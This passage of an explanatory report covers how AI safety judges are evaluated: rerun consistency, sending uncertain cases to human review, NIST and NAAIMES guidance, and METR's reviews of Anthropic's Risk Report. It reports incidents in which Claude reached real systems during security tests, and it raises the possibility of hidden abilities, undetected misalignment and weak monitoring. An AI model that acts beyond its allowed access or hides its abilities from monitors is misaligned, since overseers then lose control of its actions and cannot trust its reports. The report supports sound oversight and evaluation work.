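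The changes also matter more when fewer rulings support a conclusion. One of the exercise's published findings, which rested on 15 rulings, appeared in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the count changed for every judge that Epstein reran. A finding that rested on 190 rulings appeared in all nine games on every judge's first run and dropped to eight in only one repeat. Epstein recommends publishing the number of rulings behind each conclusion and how often the judge's rulings change when it is rerun.

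### Sending uncertain cases to people

An operator with too many items for people to review can send them only those the tool marks as uncertain. This works if most of the tool's mistakes are among those items. Liu and colleagues found that the guards of 2024 were badly overconfident, and Epstein's panel gave no useful warning either. Its members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. The panel changed the rulebook's outcome about as often when its members were close to agreement (9.1%) as when they were far apart (10.5%). These figures measure departures from the rulebook, not mistakes, but they give no support for using the members' disagreement to choose cases for review.

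Referral can also distort a comparison between models. If a judge declines to rate the hardest responses and one chatbot produces more of them, leaving those responses out makes that chatbot look better or worse than it is. Dorner and colleagues raise this objection to judges that abstain. People should therefore label the referred items and include them in the rate.

The more serious gap is among items the tool passes with confidence, because nobody reviews them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a failure of this kind. The company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during security tests, and found three incidents. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed this set, which contained a fourth incident, only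 while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test of the search's sensitivity. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Labelling a random sample of the items a tool has passed gives a better estimate when faults are fairly common. For very rare faults, evaluators may have to plant known examples, as Gupta and colleagues did for Bloom.

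Human review is also imperfect, as Anthropic's study of permission requests showed. Referring cases to people is more likely to work if each person receives few cases and has time to read them.

### What institutions ask for

The guidance issued by NIST, a US agency, sets no minimum accuracy for a safety judge. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of recommended practices, AI 800-2, and asked for comments by 31 March 2026. It says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft's recommended practices are voluntary.

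In a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST tested 22 leading models on three public benchmarks and found that a method called a generalised linear mixed model often measured the statistical uncertainty of their scores more precisely than current techniques. Those benchmarks have answer keys, so an evaluator who uses a model to grade answers would still have to account for its grading mistakes.

In August, NIST also published a draft framework for organisations that want to design their own tests. The framework has four stages and covers language models and agents, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A test of its own suits the pharmacy chain better than a general benchmark, because the chain can build it around its customers and policy.

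There is less guidance on the hardest cases. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July that excludes tests in which someone deliberately attacks a system. NAAIMES also left out agent evaluations, although it says many of the document's practices apply to them, and it refers readers to other guides, including NIST's draft and one by METR.

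Another check is outside review, which METR has done for Anthropic's August *Risk Report*. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the claim that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess in October was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

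They also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. A finding of low risk is strong evidence only if the same methods would probably have given a different result for a dangerous model. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, or forms of misalignment that are harder to find than it expects. Its report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may catch faults in the argument, but it is poorly suited to finding a weakness that Claude shares with the models under assessment.

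Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk from AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But after seeing extensive private data, it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
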